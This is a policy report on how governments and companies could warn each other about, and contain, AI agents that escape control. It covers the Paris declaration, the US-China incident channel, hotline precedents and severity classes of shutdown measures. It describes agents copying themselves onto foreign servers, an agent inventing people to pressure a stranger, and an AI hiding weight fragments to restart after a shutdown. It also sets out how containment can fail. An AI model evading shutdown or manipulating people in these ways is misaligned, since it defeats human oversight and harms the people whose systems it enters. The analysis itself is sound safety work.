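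In the months after the incidents of July 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not join this call to action. On 9 November, France launched a declaration in Paris that commits governments and companies to early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* Its supporters include Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither that report nor Nichols' *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the United States or China among the governments supporting it.

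The Paris declaration has an advantage over the government networks because some of the companies holding the evidence have signed it. But it is voluntary, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted by Global News, agreed with the declaration's contents but predicted that it would fail unless regulators followed it up.

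So a serious scare produced promises but no binding duties. Chatham House could reply that the damage was too small to change anyone's calculations. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any crisis that fails to produce an agreement can be called too small. Even if Chatham House is right and a larger crisis does produce a treaty, the treaty will come too late to help that crisis's victims. Partners will need to reach one another within hours, so they need the phone numbers, staff and practice beforehand.

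### The night two models went dark

Even when partner governments work together, they depend heavily on the United States, where most developers of frontier models have their headquarters. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

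The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company saw, the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it revealed. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company and the government had also been in a bitter dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, though the dispute had shown signs of easing.

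A US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Anthropic mentions no exception for allies in its account. AISI's British staff were foreign nationals like any others, although AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only weeks before. AISI was running Mythos 5 again in its own tests by 25 July, 43 days after the order. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

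The episode is partly reassuring for partners facing an uncontrolled agent, because one order from Washington took a model out of service around the world. The Dutch official would want such an order if the agent still relied on the developer's servers.

The same order could also do harm in a crisis. Any partners using the model to search their networks for the agent would lose access without warning. Partners' institutes could no longer test how the model behaves. If foreign engineers at the company were locked out too, some of the people who understood the model best would be unable to help. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem in July, when commercial models' safety filters blocked its investigation.

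Partners could ask Washington for a standing exemption that lets named staff at their institutes and cyber emergency teams keep access to a model during a suspension. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and the exemption would fit naturally there. The United States would have to be confident that those staff could not leak the model's abilities, which is a reasonable condition.

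### What can a country without a frontier developer offer?

Countries without a leading AI company still have authority, evidence and expertise that matter in an emergency. Singapore and Ireland have authority over the machines in the freight case, and the Netherlands has the deployer's records. Victims' logs record what an agent did after its developer could no longer see it. AISI's July tests also produced independent evidence about American models, which is useful to any government that doubts a developer's own account. At the Paris meeting, Britain and Japan offered the expertise of their institutes.

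In return, such a country can reasonably demand a direct warning when an agent touches its systems, enough technical detail to search for further damage, and an explanation if a model its hospitals or banks use is about to become unavailable. The American guidance of October 2026 does not guarantee this. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, notifying government is one of ten voluntary practices for developers. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company and may benefit from such worries, but the Medicare case supports his point.

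A country's strongest leverage is access to its market. Britain is considering a law that would make companies report serious AI incidents, and the law could apply to any developer that sells there, wherever it is based. If a small country tried this alone, a developer might leave. Leaving would be harder if several countries had the same rule. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, in which middle powers were stronger when they worked together.

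This pressure works better for getting reports than for stopping an agent. xAI could satisfy each government separately by blocking images in that country, but a developer cannot withdraw an uncontrolled agent from one country and leave it running in another. Middle powers would also need cooperation from the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global protections against loss of control, but that it needs both countries' support.

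## How can rival governments warn each other?

Partner governments usually take a warning as an offer of help, but a rival has to consider that it may be a trick, an excuse for something the sender did on purpose, or an attempt to find out what the recipient knows. Rivals therefore need to set up and test a communication channel before the emergency.

Suppose the freight agent starts another copy of itself on rented machines in Shanghai, and the copy begins breaking into Chinese ports' computers. The Chinese authorities would see an intrusion from a foreign company's account and might well suspect a foreign government. Western governments could use a channel to warn China that there had been an accident, deny ordering an attack, with evidence, and ask China to switch off the machines, which only it can reach. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has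 warned that major powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

### What a channel needs

Each side needs named staff on duty at all hours to answer the line. They must understand AI agents and have permission, in advance, to acknowledge a warning and pass on technical details. If they have to consult a minister first, their reply will be delayed until the minister is available.

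Both sides also have to know that a message is genuine. Software can now imitate a caller's voice, and in AISI's July tests an agent invented several people to put pressure on a stranger. A standard method of authentication has four steps:

1. Officials meet in person and exchange a secret key, which is a long random number.
2. The sender's computer uses the key and the message to calculate a short code, and sends the code with the message.
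3. The receiver's computer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key.
4. If the codes match, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way.

With a 128-bit authentication code, a forger without the key has one chance in 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) of guessing the code correctly. Someone who steals the key can forge messages, so governments should keep it on a machine with no internet connection. Authentication also shows only who sent a warning, and that government could still be lying.

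Agreed message types save time and reduce mistranslation. An AI channel could start with five:

| Message | What it should contain | What the sender can leave out | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | When the agent acted, and the addresses and passwords it is using | The model's name and abilities | Confirms receipt and searches its own systems |
| Denial | Who was running the agent, and records of its instructions | Unrelated company secrets | Compares the records with its own evidence |
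| Request for help | The machines or accounts involved, and the action wanted | The full history of the incident | Acts, refuses or gives a time for its answer |
| Update | What has changed, including any mistake in earlier messages | Anything still unconfirmed | Revises its response |
| Test | An agreed phrase | Everything else | Replies at once |

The line also has to keep working during an attack that the governments need to discuss. If a severe cyberattack has a 10% chance of disabling any one link, two links that fail independently would both go down in 1% of such attacks. But if both links run the same software, a single flaw could disable them together, and the second would add very little protection. A satellite link and a cable that use different equipment from each other at each end are therefore better than two copies of one system.

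Finally, the staff need practice. Tests reveal broken equipment and outdated contact lists, and they show each side what normal use of the line looks like.

### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the end of the crisis, he was broadcasting his reply on the radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

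The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, although films usually show a red telephone. Text gave translators time to work and leaders time to think, and each side wrote in its own language. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government supplied coding tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages from literature. A Finnish farmer once accidentally cut the cable with his plough. The two countries later added satellite links.

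American and Soviet leaders first relied on the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship and explained why. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but didn't know their purpose, so the message prevented a possible misunderstanding with very little effort.

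A 1971 agreement required each side to use such links to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement is a useful precedent for AI because it covers events that no government ordered and requires a warning even before anyone knows the cause.

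In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centres, which opened in 1988, are staffed day and night and mostly exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, in standard formats. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices in the treaty's first 12 years, or nearly six a day.

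In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres' link for messages about cyber incidents as well, and in 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russia received the warning but denied interfering, and the message could not settle that dispute. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

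India and Pakistan have a military hotline whose staff normally speak every week. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador tried to call Chinese officials but could not reach anyone in authority for about 12 hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

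The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. But in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled planned talks between senior commanders and defence officials, as well as meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, and the American defence secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military communication until that November.

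These failures were largely political and had little to do with equipment. Chinese officials have often argued that safety arrangements help American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, so they have seen less reason to maintain the arrangements. Chinese officers also need political approval before they speak to foreigners in a crisis, and nobody wants to give it before the leadership has decided what happened. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger.

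The lines that worked were used regularly, so handling messages was part of someone's ordinary job. Staff could send or receive a notice without a new political decision. Both governments also believed the line benefited them, even when relations were bad. There are too few cases to tell which of these mattered most, and fear may explain much of the difference between the lines that worked and those that didn't. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, whereas the United States and China have never had a comparable scare.

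An AI channel would need its own routine uses, because AI has no equivalent of a scheduled missile test. Besides sending test messages, the staff could exchange addresses that both governments consider malicious, or announce large security tests in which agents have internet access. With such a notice, a victim of AISI's July tests would have known whom to call.

### How the AI channel came about

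The idea of an AI channel between the United States and China dates from November 2023, when Xi Jinping met President Biden in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but four people who attended said the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

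That November, the two presidents did agree that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, the China specialist Robert Daly calls this the first nuclear agreement of its kind between the two countries. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found little interest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

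In the spring of 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. At the May summit in Beijing, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI.

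In early September, the United States and China both signed principles on emerging technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Later that month, their trade negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that it was the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, not the first ever.

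### What the two governments wrote in September

The presidents met in Washington a few days later. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own summary, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
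| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel "for SI incidents" | A bilateral channel "for AI incidents" |

The summaries match closely apart from the name. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. By that definition, no "SI incident" has ever happened. The people who run the channel should define in writing which incidents it covers, so that nobody can use the ambiguity as a reason to stay silent.

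Neither summary defines an incident, sets a deadline or names the staff. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the next day, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### From the November speech to Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The word "serious" narrows the September wording, though Bessent did not define it in the reported remarks. The channel seems to have still been unfinished more than six weeks after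 the summit.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Before the summit, experts expected it to happen in Shenzhen or around the time of the summit, and the presidents' conversation may have counted as that round. But by early December, there was no public sign of a separate session between officials, an opening date for the channel or a list of people who would run it.

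The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* reports that it will take place on 14 and 15 December, with new technologies among the main topics. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are likely to meet there.

Bessent leads the American side and has worked on the dialogue with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men have enough authority to get an agreement through their governments. But they also handle trade, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, either government might cancel the AI talks along with other talks. However, the AI talks may be able to survive trade disputes. On 16 November, the United States tightened its restrictions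 on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the presidents still discussed AI three days later.

The Chinese and US militaries communicate separately from their governments' AI dialogue. From 18 to 20 November, their officers met in Shanghai for annual talks on safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The two militaries also set up a working group on crisis communication in 2020. If an AI agent moved from a company's servers into a military network, neither the military talks nor the AI dialogue would fully cover it, so the officials responsible for each need at least each other's phone numbers.

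### An understanding that nobody wrote down

After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the promise. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

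The American broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. Xi's published remarks are about human control of AI in general and don't mention military decisions. The understanding covers more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is known only from one official's account of a conversation.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. He favours clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may otherwise rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

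The understanding could also discourage some warnings. If a military AI system acted without orders, a government that warned its rival would also be admitting that it had broken its promise. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt warning counts in the sender's favour.

### Who would call, and about what?

Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen meeting disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

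If an American developer's agent had entered a Chinese government portal, as one entered Australia's Medicare portal, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning as soon as the intrusion was discovered. Chan's probably would not have, unless the intrusion caused serious damage. Triolo's trigger gives the victim time to act, but it could produce many warnings, since OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity in 2026.

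The two ideas could be combined, with technical staff exchanging short notices about unauthorised access and warnings about serious harm also going to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance. This would apply both to accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research and to deliberate attacks that use AI.

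Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Above all, he said, each government would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States still had no such national rules in November.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a standing dialogue in which companies would take part directly. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical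 world.

The review of past incidents is attractive because it would let both sides compare what they knew and when. However, the proposal is modelled on the maritime safety talks that China cancelled in 2022. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. The talks' return and the Shanghai meeting in November support this. But a dialogue that takes a year or more to resume is no use in a week-long emergency, so the incident line should keep working even when the wider dialogue stops.

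Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, doubts that the two governments will go much further. He said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal.

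Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. McGuire may be right about the limits of cooperation, but assigning staff, agreeing on message types and setting a test schedule are well within them, because none of these steps requires either country to slow its AI industry or hand over technology.

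### What each government refuses to discuss

The US government rejects international control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that people had to watch AI and be careful. He also does not want to share America's technological lead. Bessent told CNBC in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails. In November, he said the lead was also the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

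The main evidence of Beijing's resistance to slowing down AI is what it has agreed to discuss. In May, its foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as a way to promote AI development and improve AI governance. Sullivan's account suggests that Chinese officials would see a proposed slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts his remark with Xi's more measured call for both countries to keep AI under human control.

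These limits still allow an incident channel because a warning doesn't regulate anyone. They are a greater obstacle to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, since a detailed test for dangerous abilities can show a rival what those abilities are and how to bring them out.

### Would a warning give too much away?

A government may fear that a warning will reveal what its models can do. The warning may also expose a flaw in widely used software before anyone has fixed it. Disclosure is a serious problem if the agent came from a military programme or a secret model, so governments will probably withhold some warnings. The 1971 nuclear agreement raised a similar difficulty, but it called for each side to report an accident without requiring either to disclose how its weapons worked.

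For most commercial incidents, the first message can be a short list of addresses and passwords, which does not identify the model. If the agent is using an unknown flaw, the sender can name the product to disconnect and keep the method secret until the manufacturer has a fix. Even the product's name would help a hostile government a little, so officials would have to weigh that against the harm the agent was doing. The secrecy may not last long anyway. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the July attack one day after making the connection.

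Warnings can also be false. An outsider might impersonate a government, though authentication should prevent this unless the outsider has stolen the key. Or the government itself might lie, perhaps to make a rival disconnect its ports or to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiver can protect itself by starting with measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as blocking an address for an hour, while its staff compare the warning with their own records. It should require much stronger evidence before shutting down a national network. Exchanging routine notices also discourages lying, because a government that has sent many accurate ones has a reputation to lose.

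### What if one side stays silent on purpose?

The events of 2022 and 2023 show that a government may withhold communication as leverage. It might also keep quiet about an AI incident because the incident is hurting a rival. The best reason to warn the rival anyway is that the government expects to need a warning itself later.

Suppose a country loses 1 unit by sending a warning and the receiver gains 10. Each of the two countries is equally likely to have the next incident to report, and if one keeps quiet, the other stops warning it for good. While both keep warning each other, each gains an average of (10 − 1)/2, or 4.5 units, per incident. If the chance of another incident after each one is p, they can expect p/(1 − p) more incidents. A country that keeps quiet avoids losing 1 unit now but gives up an expected 4.5 × p/(1 − p) units later, so it does better by warning as long as p is above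 about 18%.

If the sender counts half of its rival's loss as its own gain, it effectively loses 6 units by sending a warning, instead of 1. Its average gain from a future incident is then only (10 − 6)/2, or 2, and p must be above 75%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two governments that see AI as a contest need to expect many more incidents before they will warn each other reliably.

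The pace of incidents in 2026 suggests that p is high. The calculation also assumes that each side can tell when the other has kept quiet, which is often untrue. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese system and left few traces, China might never learn that Washington had known about it. Regular reviews of past incidents and independent detection by victims, companies and other governments would make silence somewhat riskier.

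Governments also have more reason to warn each other when an agent has spread across borders. If the freight agent had copies in Shanghai and California, neither China nor the United States could remove it alone, and information that helped one would soon help the other. A government is most tempted to stay silent when the agent is only in its rival's systems and seems likely to stay there.

### Russia and other rivals

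No public agreement extends the AI channel to Russia. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint "peace declaration". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China's foreign minister said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. That coordination might eventually give officials a place to raise AI incidents.

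The United States and Russia may not need a new communication line to warn each other about AI. The link between their risk reduction centres already has trained staff and a precedent for messages about cyber incidents. If the two governments still wanted to cooperate, they could add a standard form for AI incidents without negotiating a new institution. Rival governments can also use the UN directory of cyber contacts.

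Other countries would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass warnings through the bilateral channel. If the freight agent's copy in Shanghai attacked Chinese ports, the Dutch government could call Beijing through its embassy, but it could not use the channel itself. The United States could forward the message, but it might hesitate to vouch for facts it had not checked. A simple improvement would be to let either side relay a third country's warning under that country's name, so the official who received it would know whom to call back.

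## What could governments and companies do to stop an agent already at large?

Once a warning reaches the right people, they have to decide what to switch off. Responders would normally start with the mildest measures, but if the agent is copying itself, they have little time to see whether these measures work.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three severity classes:

- Class 0 measures are local and disrupt at most one data centre.
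- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure over a wide area, including power supplies and factories, even though the side effects would be catastrophic.

The table sorts the main measures into these classes. The speeds are rough estimates and count only the time after somebody knows what to switch off.

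| Measure | Class | Who can order it | Help needed abroad | Speed | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model on the developer's servers | 0 | The developer, or its government where the law allows | Little, unless the servers are abroad | Minutes to hours | Service for the model's customers |
| Cancel passwords and other credentials | 0 | Whoever issued them | Every foreign company the agent has entered | Minutes each, but days to find them all | Access for legitimate users |
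| Patch software | 0 | The maker writes the patch, and owners install it | Owners everywhere | Days to months | Usually little |
| Suspend cloud accounts | 0 | The cloud provider, or a court or government | The host government, if the provider refuses | Minutes | Other customers' work, if the provider picks the wrong account |
| Deny computing power | 1 | Cloud providers and governments | Providers wherever suitable chips are for rent | Hours to days | Many businesses and public services |
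| Isolate networks | 1 | Network operators, or governments with emergency powers | Operators on the other side of each link | Hours | Payments, phone calls and remote work |
| Shut down the internet in a region or worldwide | 1 or 2 | National governments; nobody has worldwide authority | Nearly every country, for a worldwide shutdown | Hours for some countries | Trade, supply chains and emergency services |
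| Cut power and production | 2 | National leaders | Every country where the agent is running | Hours to days | Food, water and medical care |

### What companies can do on their own

A developer can refuse an agent's requests without anyone else's permission, and no other measure is as quick or precise. But the developer needs an accurate list of the model versions it is running. OpenAI overlooked one version in July 2026 and did not shut it down until nine days after linking the attack to its models.

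Cancelling passwords also works against an agent that runs on stolen weights, but each company can cancel only the ones it issued.

Patching removes a flaw that the agent uses to get into computers, but it does not remove an agent that is already inside. It can also be very slow. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, Conficker, a worm that copied itself from one computer to another, began to exploit the flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Millions of computers with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch.

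Cloud contracts usually let a provider suspend a customer who is causing harm. The American provider in the freight case could therefore switch off the machines in Singapore without waiting for the government there. The provider should first copy the data on them, because the evidence may otherwise be lost.

All these measures work best when taken early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and regularly rehearse their escalation procedures.

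### Shutting down computers and networks

If responders cannot identify the agent's accounts, they could try to deny it computing power more broadly. Cloud providers could stop renting advanced chips to new customers, pause large jobs or close whole groups of data centres. This would hinder a large model far more than a small one running on home computers. It would work only if nearly all providers took part, since the agent needs only one that will rent to it.

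Governments could also order operators to isolate parts of a network. In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister order the regulator to suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear how far that power reaches if the threat is software that no enemy controls.

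A government can shut down its country's internet quickly if it has power over a few large providers. During mass protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Most of the country's network went offline within about an hour and stayed offline for five days. A shutdown would be harder in countries with many independent operators.

### How well supported are the severity classes?

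Gruetzemacher's classes are a reasonable way to describe how disruptive a response is, but they are less useful for deciding when to act. He proposes that responders move to a higher class when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the new measures would do. This doesn't account for the chance that the measures will fail. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and have a 20% chance of preventing further harm. It would be worthwhile only if that harm would exceed $50 billion. The same reasoning applies to any measure with uncertain effects.

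He also classifies some measures inconsistently. AI tools that fight a rogue agent appear in Class 0 in one place and Class 1 in another. He puts network shutdowns and coordinated international action in Class 1 when an AI deliberately resists control, but puts shutdowns across several countries in Class 2 when the loss of control is accidental. The internet shutdown in the table could therefore belong to Class 1 or Class 2.

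The framework is based on argument and comparison with other fields, and nobody has tested it in an exercise or a real incident. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear and that he has left out international coordination.

Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they go outside their safety limits. These precedents give fairly good support to Gruetzemacher's recommendation of similar "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control. For example, a cloud provider could automatically pause any account that suddenly rents an unusual number of machines. He argues that if the mechanism fails, it should leave the system disconnected. That is sensible for a test environment but could be dangerous for a system that runs a hospital.

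If an AI resists control, he expects people to authorise each step, and he warns that hidden copies could restart when the networks come back. In his most elaborate example, an AI spreads pieces of its weights across home devices and leaves a program that monitors the news for signs that the shutdown is ending. This is speculative, but a forgotten copy could be restarted without any such plan.

### RAND's study of extreme measures

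*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options for stopping an AI that has already spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power grids below. Vermeer estimates that the pulse would be strong enough to cause this damage over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions.

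Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn the real effect without setting off a pulse. The damage to power and communications might harm people more than the AI, especially if the AI had backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. He concludes that the option may not be viable.

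A worldwide internet shutdown would do less physical damage but also faces great obstacles. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- Stopping the systems that route traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, because only 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
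- Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time.

An internet shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

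The third option is to use other AI tools against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But a tool under strict human control might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI, and one with more freedom might get out of control itself. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

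He suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then an internet shutdown, with nuclear explosions as a last resort. But a shutdown could cut off AI tools that need the network to reach the remaining copies, a weakness he does not address.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Governments therefore need to prevent such a crisis and agree in advance on how to respond together. His study is good evidence against relying on one dramatic step by the United States. It provides little evidence on whether a coordinated response would work, because he excluded local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Smith and colleagues found that isolating data centres was among the measures players preferred in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and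 builds on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How companies and registries fought Conficker

The response to the Conficker worm shows what many organisations can achieve together without a treaty. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each day, the infected computers calculated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list, so they only had to register one of those names and put instructions there.

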